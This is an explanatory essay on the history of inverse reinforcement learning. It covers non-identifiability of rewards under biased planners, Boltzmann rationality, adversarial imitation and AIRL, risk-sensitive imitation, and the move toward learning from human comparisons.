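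The café problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" and reversing the signs of the rewards turns "Alice wants the café and chooses well" into "Alice wants to avoid the café and chooses badly". The program stays about the same length. The same trick works for any biased planner, so we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

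Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the useless explanations still do well under measures that include running time. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the explanation with no rewards. Someone could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a contrived explanation could meet that requirement by treating some situations one way and the rest another.

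They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible want or a reasonable attempt to satisfy it. Observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge each other's irrationality and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The biased planner models of 2015 and 2016 already made such assumptions. Every agent in the restaurant problems pursued its rewards, even if impatiently, rather than ignoring or avoiding them, so the theorem doesn't rule those models out.

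### What the Boltzmann assumption settles, and what it leaves open

Boltzmann rationality removes the ambiguity about the planner by fixing the planner in advance. If Alice turns towards the café 73% of the time and β = 1, the café must be worth 1 more to her than the doughnuts. A learner can't reverse the rewards, because the formula would then predict 27%. It also can't suppose that she ignores them, because the formula makes her choices depend on them. But the modeller assumed that β was positive before seeing any data, and Alice's behaviour doesn't show that it is, because β = −1 with the rewards reversed also gives 73%.

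The assumption is also hard to refute. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward function equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If temptation makes Alice choose the café only 30% of the time, a learner can assign the café ln 0.3 = −1.20 and the doughnuts ln 0.7 = −0.36, and the Boltzmann rule reproduces her choices exactly. A bias therefore doesn't cause a poor fit in a single environment. It may when one reward function must explain behaviour in several environments, which is one reason the paper recommends experiments that change the person's surroundings.

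In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains once the planner is fixed, for several kinds of data. They assumed that the learner has unlimited data, knows β and is right about how people choose.

| Data | What the learner still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
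| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how reward divides between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Some potential shaping, and the rewards of steps nobody can reach |
| Noise-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

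If the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café is one block further, an optimal Alice who turns towards the café shows only that it is worth more than 5. It could be worth 5.1 or 500. A Boltzmann-rational Alice shows more, because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much reward she loses by it. If she goes to the café 73% of the time at β = 1, it must be worth 6.

Potential shaping means attaching a number Φ to each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, this could mean giving Alice 2 points when she reaches the corner and taking them away when she leaves. Both ways out of the corner lose the same 2 points and every complete journey keeps its total, so her choices don't change. But a short clip that ends at the corner includes the 2 points she gains and not the 2 she later loses. Shaping therefore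 changes how a person who compares such clips by total reward judges them, so comparing clips can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations can.

The ambiguity over chance outcomes is more troublesome. Suppose Alice gets a table at the café half the time. Her meal might be worth 6 with or without a table, or it might be worth 10 with one and 2 without. The average is 6 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. If the café adds enough tables for everyone, a visit is still worth 6 under the first reward function but is worth 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the probabilities of outcomes change between training and use. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as the value of Alice's meal does here.

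Noise-free comparisons reveal only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength. Knowing that Alice prefers the café to the doughnuts, and the doughnuts to going hungry, doesn't tell a system whether she would risk walking to a café that may be closed. If her choices follow the Boltzmann model, the system can infer the strength of her preferences from how often she chooses each option. Oddly, this makes an erratic judge more informative than a perfect one. The inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on the system seeing each pair judged many times.

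Most of the ambiguities in the table are harmless if a system acts in the environment where it learned, because every reward function that fits the data recommends the same behaviour. Noise-free comparisons are an exception, but the simple assumptions are still attractive for this reason. However, the results describe what data would reveal about people who really were optimal or Boltzmann-rational. They don't justify treating actual people that way, and researchers did not derive formal bounds on how wrong the assumption can safely be until later.

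Knowing the right bias doesn't guarantee that the reward is identifiable either. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that for hyperbolic discounters, IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Alice's walk from the office, without the back street, shows how this can happen. She is naive, with k = 2 and no noise, and the doughnuts are worth 4. She buys doughnuts at the corner whether the café is worth 3 or 6, because 4/3 is greater than both 3/5 and 6/5. One block past the corner, she would continue to the café in either case. Her behavior is therefore the same everywhere on the map for both café values, but buying doughnuts is a mistake only if the café is worth 6.

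This problem can't arise with an optimal demonstrator, because copying its behaviour is already the best thing to do. Non-identifiability is therefore a more serious problem for models of biased planners than for the standard models, even when the modeller has the bias exactly right. But this result came years after researchers changed their methods, so it can't explain why they did.

### Learning the planner from data

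By 2019, an obvious alternative to choosing a bias by hand was to let a neural network learn how people plan. Shah and colleagues tested this in small worlds with simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Their experiment is relevant to both explanations for the field's change of direction.

Each world was a random 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. Six of the twelve kinds of demonstrator chose the action they calculated to be best: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that over- or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added.

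The learned planner was a value iteration network. An ordinary planner repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of the squares around it. The network imitates this with layers that combine the values of neighbouring squares and then keep the value of the best action. Because it learns the weights in these layers, it can learn a particular way of planning badly. The network can also be used to infer rewards. With the weights held fixed, gradient descent adjusts the rewards until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

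The impossibility theorem applies to a learner that adjusts the weights and the rewards together without other information or assumptions. Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this, both assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid. In Algorithm 1, the learner received 8,000 policies, 7,000 of them with their true rewards. It learned the planner from those 7,000 and then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000 grids. In Algorithm 2, the learner received 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first trained the network to imitate 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. This initial training built in the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

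Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting policy earned. The averages below for the two groups of six come from their figures for individual demonstrators.

| Planner used by the learner | Optimal demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes no noise | 98.1% | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |
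| Network, learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.9% | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network, near-optimal start, joint learning (Algorithm 2) | 88.5% | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network, trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 73.9% | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network, trained to be optimal | 87.3% | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, joint learning from scratch | 2.6% | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

The paper labels the variants of Algorithm 2 inconsistently. Its text gives 86.2% for the optimal demonstrator, but in the full results this figure appears under "Coord w/ init", a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as joint training, so the table here uses "Joint w/ init".

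The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Because the grid has both positive and negative rewards, a random guess at the reward function should earn about zero, and joint learning from scratch did hardly better. Yet it was the best method at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, with 72.4% correct against 62.0% for Algorithm 1. The exact planner recovered that demonstrator's rewards almost perfectly but predicted only 25.7% of its actions. These grids often have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's accuracy. A method can therefore predict behaviour well while learning nothing useful about what the demonstrator wants, and this problem, which Christiano described for infinite data and unlimited computers, also occurs when both are limited.

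A fairly weak assumption was enough to make it work. Starting the network near optimality raised the average from 2.6% to 86.4%. The good starting point explained only part of this gain, since the same network earned 67.0% without the later joint training. In these grids, then, a bias could be learned despite non-identifiability, though not without any assumptions.

### Was the approximation the real problem?

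Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. They base this on the drop from 98.1% to 86.9% for the optimal demonstrator, about 11 percentage points. But an optimal demonstrator has no biases to learn, so the comparison measures the loss but not the benefit.

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, however, learning the planner from known rewards earned 9.8 points more than assuming Boltzmann rationality with the same kind of network, nearly as much as the 11-point loss from approximation. It also earned almost 18 points more than the exact planner. The loss from approximation varied between demonstrators. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the learned planner earned 98.5% and 98.8%, about as much as the exact planner earned from an optimal demonstrator,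 while assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 77.3% and 74.5%. But for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, the learned planner earned 79.2%, less than the 84.1% from assuming Boltzmann rationality.

The exact planner's average is low because it made no allowance for noise. It earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was an otherwise optimal planner with Boltzmann noise, but when the demonstrator was biased and not noisy, it earned 96.1% for the naive discounter and 97.5% for the overconfident planner. These results would make Boltzmann rationality look like a sensible compromise, since ignoring random error did great harm in these grids and ignoring systematic error usually did little.

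The grids may have made learning from a biased demonstrator look easier than it is. The best policy in them is mostly to go to the most rewarding square and stay there, so a learner does well as long as it can identify that square. A biased demonstrator often gets there eventually, although an Alice who always stops for doughnuts never does.

The table omits the most important competitor, standard IRL, which would use an exact planner with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues tested the noise only inside a network, to keep the comparison fair by having the same approximation affect every method. If exact planning had added 11 points to the Boltzmann network's 79.7%, the result would have been about 91%, roughly level with the learned planner. That is only a guess, because the network's errors varied so much between demonstrators.

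The experiment therefore gives some support to both explanations. Non-identifiability made extra assumptions necessary, and the approximations needed to learn a planner cancelled much of the benefit of those assumptions. The size of the second effect may depend as much on this network as on the approach, because the network ran only ten rounds of updates, which Shah later thought was probably too few for it to represent optimal planning exactly. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would cope with a real person's biases.

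### Known rewards, and second thoughts

Algorithm 1 needs tasks in which the learner already knows what the person wants. Experiments and games can both provide such tasks. In a 2020 podcast interview with Shah, the host, Daniel Filan, mentioned experiments that pay people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility and would rather have a ticket than nothing, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward up to scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game, who gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the reward is fixed and there are some restrictions on what the player might believe, the learner can infer those beliefs from the player's choices.

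In later work, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses behaviour with known rewards to learn the mapping from behaviour to reward directly, without modelling the planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) lets the learner change the rewards. It proves that temporarily removing all rewards can make preferences identifiable again when the bias depends on the person's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, but it also describes static biases for which such interventions fail. All these methods get round the impossibility theorem by adding evidence or assumptions that passive observation doesn't provide.

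Shah had become less enthusiastic by 2020. He told Filan that he had begun the project believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. He no longer agreed with this. He had also expected known rewards to help much more than assuming near-optimality, and was surprised that the difference was so small.

Filan suggested that the variety of human biases might be an argument for Boltzmann models, since they assume so little about how people go wrong. Shah said he now mostly agreed. A useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely, he said, and the Boltzmann rule is a natural way to do both. He still expected it to need more data than a model with the correct biases, and probably to infer the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes. His argument, which doesn't involve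 computation, supports using the rule when we don't know which biases to expect. This is a more modest defence than claiming that people are Boltzmann-rational.

Shah also said he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He imagined an assistant that, when asked to plan a city, would read about urban planning, survey the future residents and keep checking its proposals with the person in charge. Filan guessed that inferring goals from demonstrations might make up a fifth of such a system's work, but Shah said he had been imagining much less.

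## 2016 to 2018: adversarial methods remove the inner planning loop

While Christiano and others asked whether behaviour can reveal what people want, robotics researchers had the more immediate problem of getting IRL to run on a robot at all. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) gave two reasons why this was hard. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and standard methods solve a planning problem "in the inner loop of an iterative cost optimization", which makes them "difficult to apply to complex, high-dimensional systems".

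In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to put a plate into a dish rack. The arm's state is 32 continuous numbers, so no program can list every state, as Ziebart and colleagues did with roads. The robot also had no model of what happens when a plate touches a rack. An exact planner, biased or not, needs such a model, so a faster computer alone would not have solved the problem.

### Sampling instead of planning

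Guided cost learning keeps the trajectory form of Boltzmann rationality. Finn and colleagues write it with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

P(trajectory ξ) = exp(−cost of ξ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finn and colleagues call computing Z the "main computational challenge" of the approach. The 2008 backward recursion can compute Z exactly for a road map, but not for a robot arm.

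Importance sampling estimates Z from a limited number of trajectories. A sampler produces the trajectories, and the learner divides exp(−cost) for each one by the probability that the sampler would produce it, then averages the results.

For example, when Alice's two options at the corner have returns of 4 (the café) and 3, Z is e⁴ + e³ = 54.6 + 20.1 = 74.7. A sampler that picks each option half the time produces estimates of 54.6/0.5 = 109 and 20.1/0.5 = 40, which average 74.7. A sampler that picks the café only 1% of the time usually produces 20.3 and occasionally 5,460. Its long-run average is also 74.7, but the average of a small batch will probably be far off. The best sampler picks the café 73% of the time, as a Boltzmann-rational Alice would, and every sample then gives exactly 74.7.

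So the ideal sampler behaves just like the person in the model, but nobody can build it in advance because it depends on the costs being learned. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the costs together. In each round, the robot tries out its current policy a few times. The learner then uses all the attempts so far to adjust the costs, lowering the cost of the demonstrated movements relative to the robot's own. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy slightly under the new costs. Guided cost learning thus adjusts the costs during a single policy search, whereas older methods ran a complete search for every adjustment.

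The policy search also has to favour randomness. Otherwise it would settle on the single best-scoring trajectory, while the modelled person sometimes takes others. Finn and colleagues checked this on a simulated point moving towards a target, where they knew the true distribution of paths. Without the term that favours randomness, the method found roughly the right average path but no variation around it. Without dividing by the sampler's probabilities, it greatly overestimated the variation.

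### Plates and almonds

In simulation, Finn and colleagues tested the method on steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole with a seven-jointed arm. It generally learned harder tasks than two earlier sampling methods could. Extra samples rarely helped the older methods, because they drew every sample from a fixed distribution.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a real robot with two tasks, which people demonstrated by moving the arm by hand. (The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but the appendix gives only 20 for the dish rack.) In the first task, placing a plate in a dish rack, the robot succeeded every time with guided cost learning and never with an older method that used a fixed sampler. A hand-written cost function they tried for this task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a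 plate. The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another, and success was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. Guided cost learning scored 84.7%, and the older method scored 10%.

The learned costs worked less well than the learned behaviour. When Finn and colleagues kept the costs from the almond-pouring task and trained a new policy on them from scratch, success fell from 84.7% to 34%. They explain that the costs tended to describe the demonstrations only locally, and that one can still succeed by keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. This is enough to perform the task, but it gives up the reward function that reward learning set out to find.

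They dealt with the ambiguity of rewards by adding assumptions about the cost function, such as that costs change smoothly over time. They also assumed that the cost falls at every step of a demonstration, because people trying to reach a goal usually make steady progress towards it. The second assumption is reasonable for someone guiding a robot arm, but Steinhardt and Evans's procrastinator would violate it on eight days out of nine.

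### Matching behaviour without finding a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* also objects that the inner loop makes many IRL algorithms "extremely expensive to run". It questions why a learner that only needs to act like the expert should look for a cost function.

The answer relies on a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Suppose Alice passes the corner once an evening and turns towards the café 73% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the entries for the corner are 0.73 for turning towards the café and 0.27 for turning towards the doughnuts. Dividing each entry by the total for the corner gives back her policy there, so each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A policy's expected cost is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the cost of that action in that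 state.

Another problem, which doesn't mention costs, is to find the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. A standard technique for such problems attaches a penalty to each constraint. The penalty for turning towards the doughnuts rises if the learner does so too often and falls if it does so too rarely. The paper proves that these penalties are the costs that maximum entropy IRL would infer. In optimisation terms, IRL is the dual of matching occupancy measures.

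Older methods were slow because they held the reward function fixed, found the best policy for it, adjusted the reward function and started again. That works well when finding the best policy is easy, but here each round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. When only the policy is needed, an algorithm can learn to match the expert's behavior directly.

An exact match would be a mistake, because a few demonstrations cover only a tiny part of a large world and the learner would have to avoid everything else. The method therefore penalises differences smoothly, using a classifier called a discriminator. It borrows this idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each round has three steps:

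1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the learner records each state and action.
2. The discriminator takes one training step towards telling these records from the demonstrator's.
3. The policy takes one reinforcement learning step, with a higher reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. A limit on the size of the step keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

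D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and the reward for that step is −ln(1 − D). If the demonstrator turns towards the café 73% of the time and the learner still does so 50% of the time, the best possible discriminator gives the café turn D = 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50) = 0.59 and the doughnut turn D = 0.27/(0.27 + 0.50) = 0.35. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.43, so the learner starts turning towards the café more often.

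The paper tested this on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, and each demonstration contained about 50 steps. The main competitor was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Small prediction errors can take the policy to states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger errors.

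| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's score | Adversarial imitation | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | 4,516 | −494 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 3,614 | 51 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 3,187 | 1,612 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 10,201 | 1,397 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4 | −67 | −11 |

Adversarial imitation almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder tasks. The exception was Reacher, a simple arm, where it did worse with four demonstrations than random movement, which scores −43. Two older methods that assume the cost is a weighted sum of features scored roughly half as high as the demonstrator on the humanoid and worse than random movement on the ant.

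The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On the humanoid task, the 80 demonstrations amount to about 4,000 steps, while the learner took 75 million steps of its own. According to the paper, this is comparable to what reinforcement learning needed to train the demonstrators from the true rewards. A method with a full inner loop would have had to repeat that training for every candidate reward function.

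### Getting a reward back out

When the imitation succeeds, the discriminator no longer provides a useful reward. If the learner turns towards the café 73% of the time, as Alice does, even the best discriminator cannot distinguish between them, so D = 0.5 for every step. The reward is then always −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and a new policy trained on it would not learn to go anywhere in particular. The earlier rewards of 0.90 and 0.43 indicated how the learner should change its behaviour at that point in training and did not estimate what Alice wants.

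Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way round this. The learner knows its own policy, so it can calculate how likely it was to produce any trajectory. If the discriminator receives that probability, q, it only has to learn the demonstrator's side of the comparison:

D(ξ) = p(ξ) / (p(ξ) + q(ξ)), where p(ξ) = exp(−cost of ξ) / Z

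They proved that training this discriminator is the same as guided cost learning. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's error is the importance sampling estimate, the cost gradient is the same as in maximum entropy IRL, and the policy is trained to keep costs low and randomness high. The two methods of 2016 were closely related, although they had different starting points.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. They also began with a complaint about scale, writing that IRL "has proven exceptionally difficult to apply to large, high-dimensional problems with unknown dynamics". By then, however, the inner loop was no longer the main obstacle. A discriminator that judges whole trajectories learned very poorly in their experiments, because its estimates varied too much. Theirs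 judges single steps:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the learner's probability of the action, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. D still ends at 0.5 everywhere, but at that point exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability of the action. For Alice at the corner, f is ln 0.73 = −0.31 for the café turn and ln 0.27 = −1.31 for the doughnut turn. These values differ by 1, as the returns do, so this discriminator retains information about her preferences.

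The information is in an awkward form, because f rewards turning left at the corner and has nothing to do with the café itself. If roadworks swap the two streets, so that a left turn now leads to the doughnuts, a policy trained on f will end up in the doughnut shop. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part, γh(s′) − h(s), has the form of potential shaping, which demonstrations alone cannot distinguish from real reward. It can absorb everything that depends on how the streets connect, leaving g as a reward for being in a particular place. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the states are sufficiently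 connected if chains of these links join them all. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and that training has fully succeeded.

The first test used random worlds with 16 states, where the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. In a harder test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The opening in the wall moved to the other side after training, so copying the old route no longer worked. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

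The most demanding test used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied by adversarial imitation scored −59, and the version that judges whole trajectories scored about −44. The learned reward was therefore still useful after the body changed, though much less effective than the true reward, while the copied behaviour did not transfer.

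Recovering a reward hardly hurt performance when the training and testing conditions were the same. With 50 demonstrations, adversarial IRL scored 1,239 on the ordinary ant and 1,840 on the half-cheetah, compared with 1,359 and 1,643 for adversarial imitation. This version of adversarial IRL learned a reward that could depend on the action as well as the state. The state-only version scored only 892 on the half-cheetah, so the restriction that makes rewards transferable can lower performance when transfer isn't needed.

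Researchers were still developing adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026, mostly for robots and simulated control, whereas chatbot companies rely mainly on RLHF.

### What the researchers were trying to fix

This is fairly direct evidence about motives. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) likewise explains that solving a planning problem in the inner loop could be "extremely costly from a computational perspective", and that the three methods had removed the need for it.

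None of the three papers mentions the difficulty of separating bias from reward, and none cites Evans and colleagues. They discuss only the non-identifiability that remains when the planner is known. Finn and colleagues reduced it by making assumptions about costs, and Fu and colleagues by using rewards that depend only on the state. The methods in these papers had never included biased planners, so the researchers were not abandoning them.

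A year after writing an essay on how hard it is to model human error, Christiano co-authored the paper that connected IRL with adversarial networks. The paper is compatible with the essay, since he had conceded that a simple error model works well enough in narrow domains.

### Why the shortcut needs a noisy optimiser

The new methods could have made biased planners faster too, if their shortcut had worked for any model of a person. It depends on a special property of Boltzmann rationality, which appears in the gradient that the learner follows when it adjusts the reward function:

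gradient = average of ∇(return) over the demonstrations − average of ∇(return) over the modelled person's trajectories

∇(return) is how much a trajectory's return changes as the learner adjusts the reward. If the reward is one number for each place, ∇(return) counts the visits to each place, and the gradient is the difference between actual and predicted visits that Ziebart and colleagues used.

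The demonstrations provide the first average. The second requires samples of what the modelled person would do under the current reward function, which the old inner loop was used to work out. Reinforcement learning that favours both high returns and randomness converges on a policy that picks each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return), at least when actions have predictable results. This is also how the model assumes the person behaves. Finn and colleagues write in their paper on adversarial networks, "Conveniently, this optimal sampling distribution is the demonstration distribution for the true cost function."

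The policy that the engineers want to produce can therefore also stand in for the human during training, so the learner doesn't need a separate simulation of the person.

The two jobs differ when the planner is biased. Suppose Alice prefers the café by 1 but gives in to doughnuts on 70% of evenings, and the learner happens to start with her true rewards. With β = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that goes to the café 73% of the time. Alice goes only 30% of the time, so the gradient for the café's reward is 0.30 − 0.73 = −0.43. The learner therefore moves away from her true rewards and stops when it values the café at 0.85 less than the doughnuts, the same wrong estimate that an exact planner with this model would reach.

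A sampler that modeled how Alice gives in to temptation would choose the café 30% of the time under the true rewards. The two averages would match, so the learner would keep those rewards.

Importance sampling can correct for a sampler that behaves differently from the modelled person only if the learner can compute the modelled person's probability for each sampled trajectory. For a noisy optimiser, the learner adds up the trajectory's rewards, exponentiates the sum and divides by the estimate of Z. For someone who discounts hyperbolically, the learner has to run the biased planner to find out how attractive each option looked at each step, given what the person expected to do next.

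One remaining way to keep a biased model is to train a second policy with the same bias as the person and use it only as the sampler. But a naive hyperbolic discounter is awkward to train by trial and error. Alice sets off from the office expecting to visit the café and then doesn't, so recordings of her actual evenings never include the future that motivated her. A learned model of her would need training on those imagined futures and separate value estimates for different delays. The exact gradient also changes, because changing the café's reward affects Alice through the future she imagines as well as the one she gets.

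The other way is to build the biased planner from differentiable operations, as Shah and colleagues later did with a neural network. But the program must then rerun the planner whenever the reward changes.

Both routes are possible in principle. Researchers could train a biased sampler gradually alongside the reward function, as guided cost learning does with its policy, and avoid solving a full planning problem in every round. But they would have to design a new learning algorithm for each bias and then train another policy to act on the inferred reward. With the Boltzmann assumption, they could use the reinforcement learning algorithms they already had.

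Copying by matching occupancy measures, however, doesn't require the demonstrator to be rational in any sense. Adversarial imitation of this Alice would, if it worked, produce a policy that buys doughnuts on 70% of evenings. The original method used the term that favours randomness in only one of its nine tasks. The rationality assumption matters when somebody uses the result to infer what Alice wants. Adversarial IRL would reward each turn with the logarithm of its probability, which fits any behaviour perfectly, so it would rank the doughnuts above the café.

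The transfer experiments couldn't reveal this problem. Fu and colleagues changed the maze and the ant's body, but their demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, so there was no bias to carry over. The human demonstrators in guided cost learning may have had biases, but the experiments measured only whether the plate and the almonds ended up in the right place.

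### Cautious imitators and risk-averse people

Attitudes to risk are a good test of this argument because researchers soon added them to adversarial imitation. Someone who dislikes risk may turn down the option with the best average outcome to avoid the chance of a bad one. Such a person isn't a noisy maximiser of expected return, whether or not their caution counts as a bias.

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that policies trained by adversarial imitation had disastrous runs more often than the demonstrators they copied. They measured this by conditional value at risk, which in their experiments is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Their method adds this quantity to the objective, so the policy learns to avoid very bad runs as well as to resemble the demonstrator.

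Santara and colleagues' method beat ordinary adversarial imitation on all five tasks. In Hopper, the average cost of the worst runs (lower is better) was −1,348 for ordinary imitation, −2,675 for the demonstrator and −3,728 for the new method. With 50 runs per policy, each figure averages about five runs. The new policy was therefore safer than the demonstrator it copied, which shows that the method makes the imitator cautious without modelling anyone's attitude to risk. Santara and colleagues say they reduce risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences".

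Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues objected to this in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018). They also used the original implementation of adversarial imitation and didn't see the poor results on risk that Santara and colleagues had reported. This didn't surprise them, because the policy is the only source of randomness in the simulated tasks, and they added noise for their experiments.

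Lacotte and colleagues' method looks for the policy with the lowest average cost among those whose worst runs are no worse than the demonstrator's. Ordinary occupancy matching can't guarantee this. They prove that when two policies' occupancy measures differ by a small amount δ, the averages over their worst runs can differ by at least δ/α, where α is the share of runs that counts as the worst. With α = 0.3, as in their experiments, that is more than three times δ.

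The demonstrator was averse to risk in two of their four tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and was an ordinary reinforcement learner in the other two. On the cart, the combined measure of average cost and risk (lower is better) was −479 for the demonstrator, −425 for their method, −398 for the method of Santara and colleagues and −350 for ordinary imitation. On the pendulum, every method fell far short of the demonstrator.

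To match a risk-averse demonstrator, Lacotte and colleagues had to replace the ordinary reinforcement learning step with a risk-averse one, as the argument about samplers implies, and this made training harder. They used 100 demonstrations, because they could learn about the worst outcomes only from the worst runs, and they started one version of their method with 100 rounds of ordinary adversarial imitation to keep it from getting stuck. The method produces a policy using a measure of risk that they chose themselves. It reproduces a demonstrator's caution without working out how much of the behaviour comes from caution and how much from what the demonstrator wants. They credit a 2018 method by Singh and others with inferring both the costs and the measure of risk.

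Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, did model a demonstrator with a human bias. Theirs is a learner that updates its estimate of an action's value after each surprise, but the surprise first passes through a curve from prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge gains and losses:

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains (y > y₀)

v(y) = −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses (y ≤ y₀)

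Here y₀ is the reference point that separates gains from losses. If k₋ is larger than k₊, losses weigh more than equal gains. The exponents control the attitude to risk, and values below 1 describe someone who avoids risk when facing gains and takes it when facing losses.

Suppose a visit to the café is worth 10 to Alice if she gets a table and 2 if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely, so the average is 6. If losses count double and both exponents are 1, her estimate Q settles at 4.67, where the weighted surprises cancel (10 − Q = 2(Q − 2)). She would choose doughnuts worth 5, although the café is better on average. A learner that assumed she maximises the average would conclude that the café is worth less than 5.

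Ratliff and Mazumdar proved that repeated updates converge on a single set of values, and that one can calculate how these values change with the model's parameters. The learner can therefore follow a gradient through the biased planner. But every parameter change shifts the values, so the learner must find them again, which brings back an inner loop. Ratliff and Mazumdar also modified the prospect theory curve near the reference point, partly to make the computation converge faster. They tested the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes, using real data on prices and travel times. In the same period, adversarial imitation was training a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 dimensions.

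## 2017 to 2023: comparisons make the planner unnecessary for inference

Adversarial methods avoided solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function, but they still had to train a policy to produce trajectories that a noisily rational person might have taken, so that the learner could compare them with the real ones. When a person only chooses between two recordings, the learner can infer the reward without such a policy, because the sum in the formula's denominator has just two terms and the learner has both recordings.

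Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method on choices of this kind. Its error model is one line long, although Christiano had called the error model "the main affair" two years earlier.

### Teaching a backflip

One goal of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was to make a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, do backflips. People can't easily demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it is unclear what reward function an engineer should write. But most people can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

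Three processes run at the same time:

1. A policy controls the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from the robot's recent movements and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
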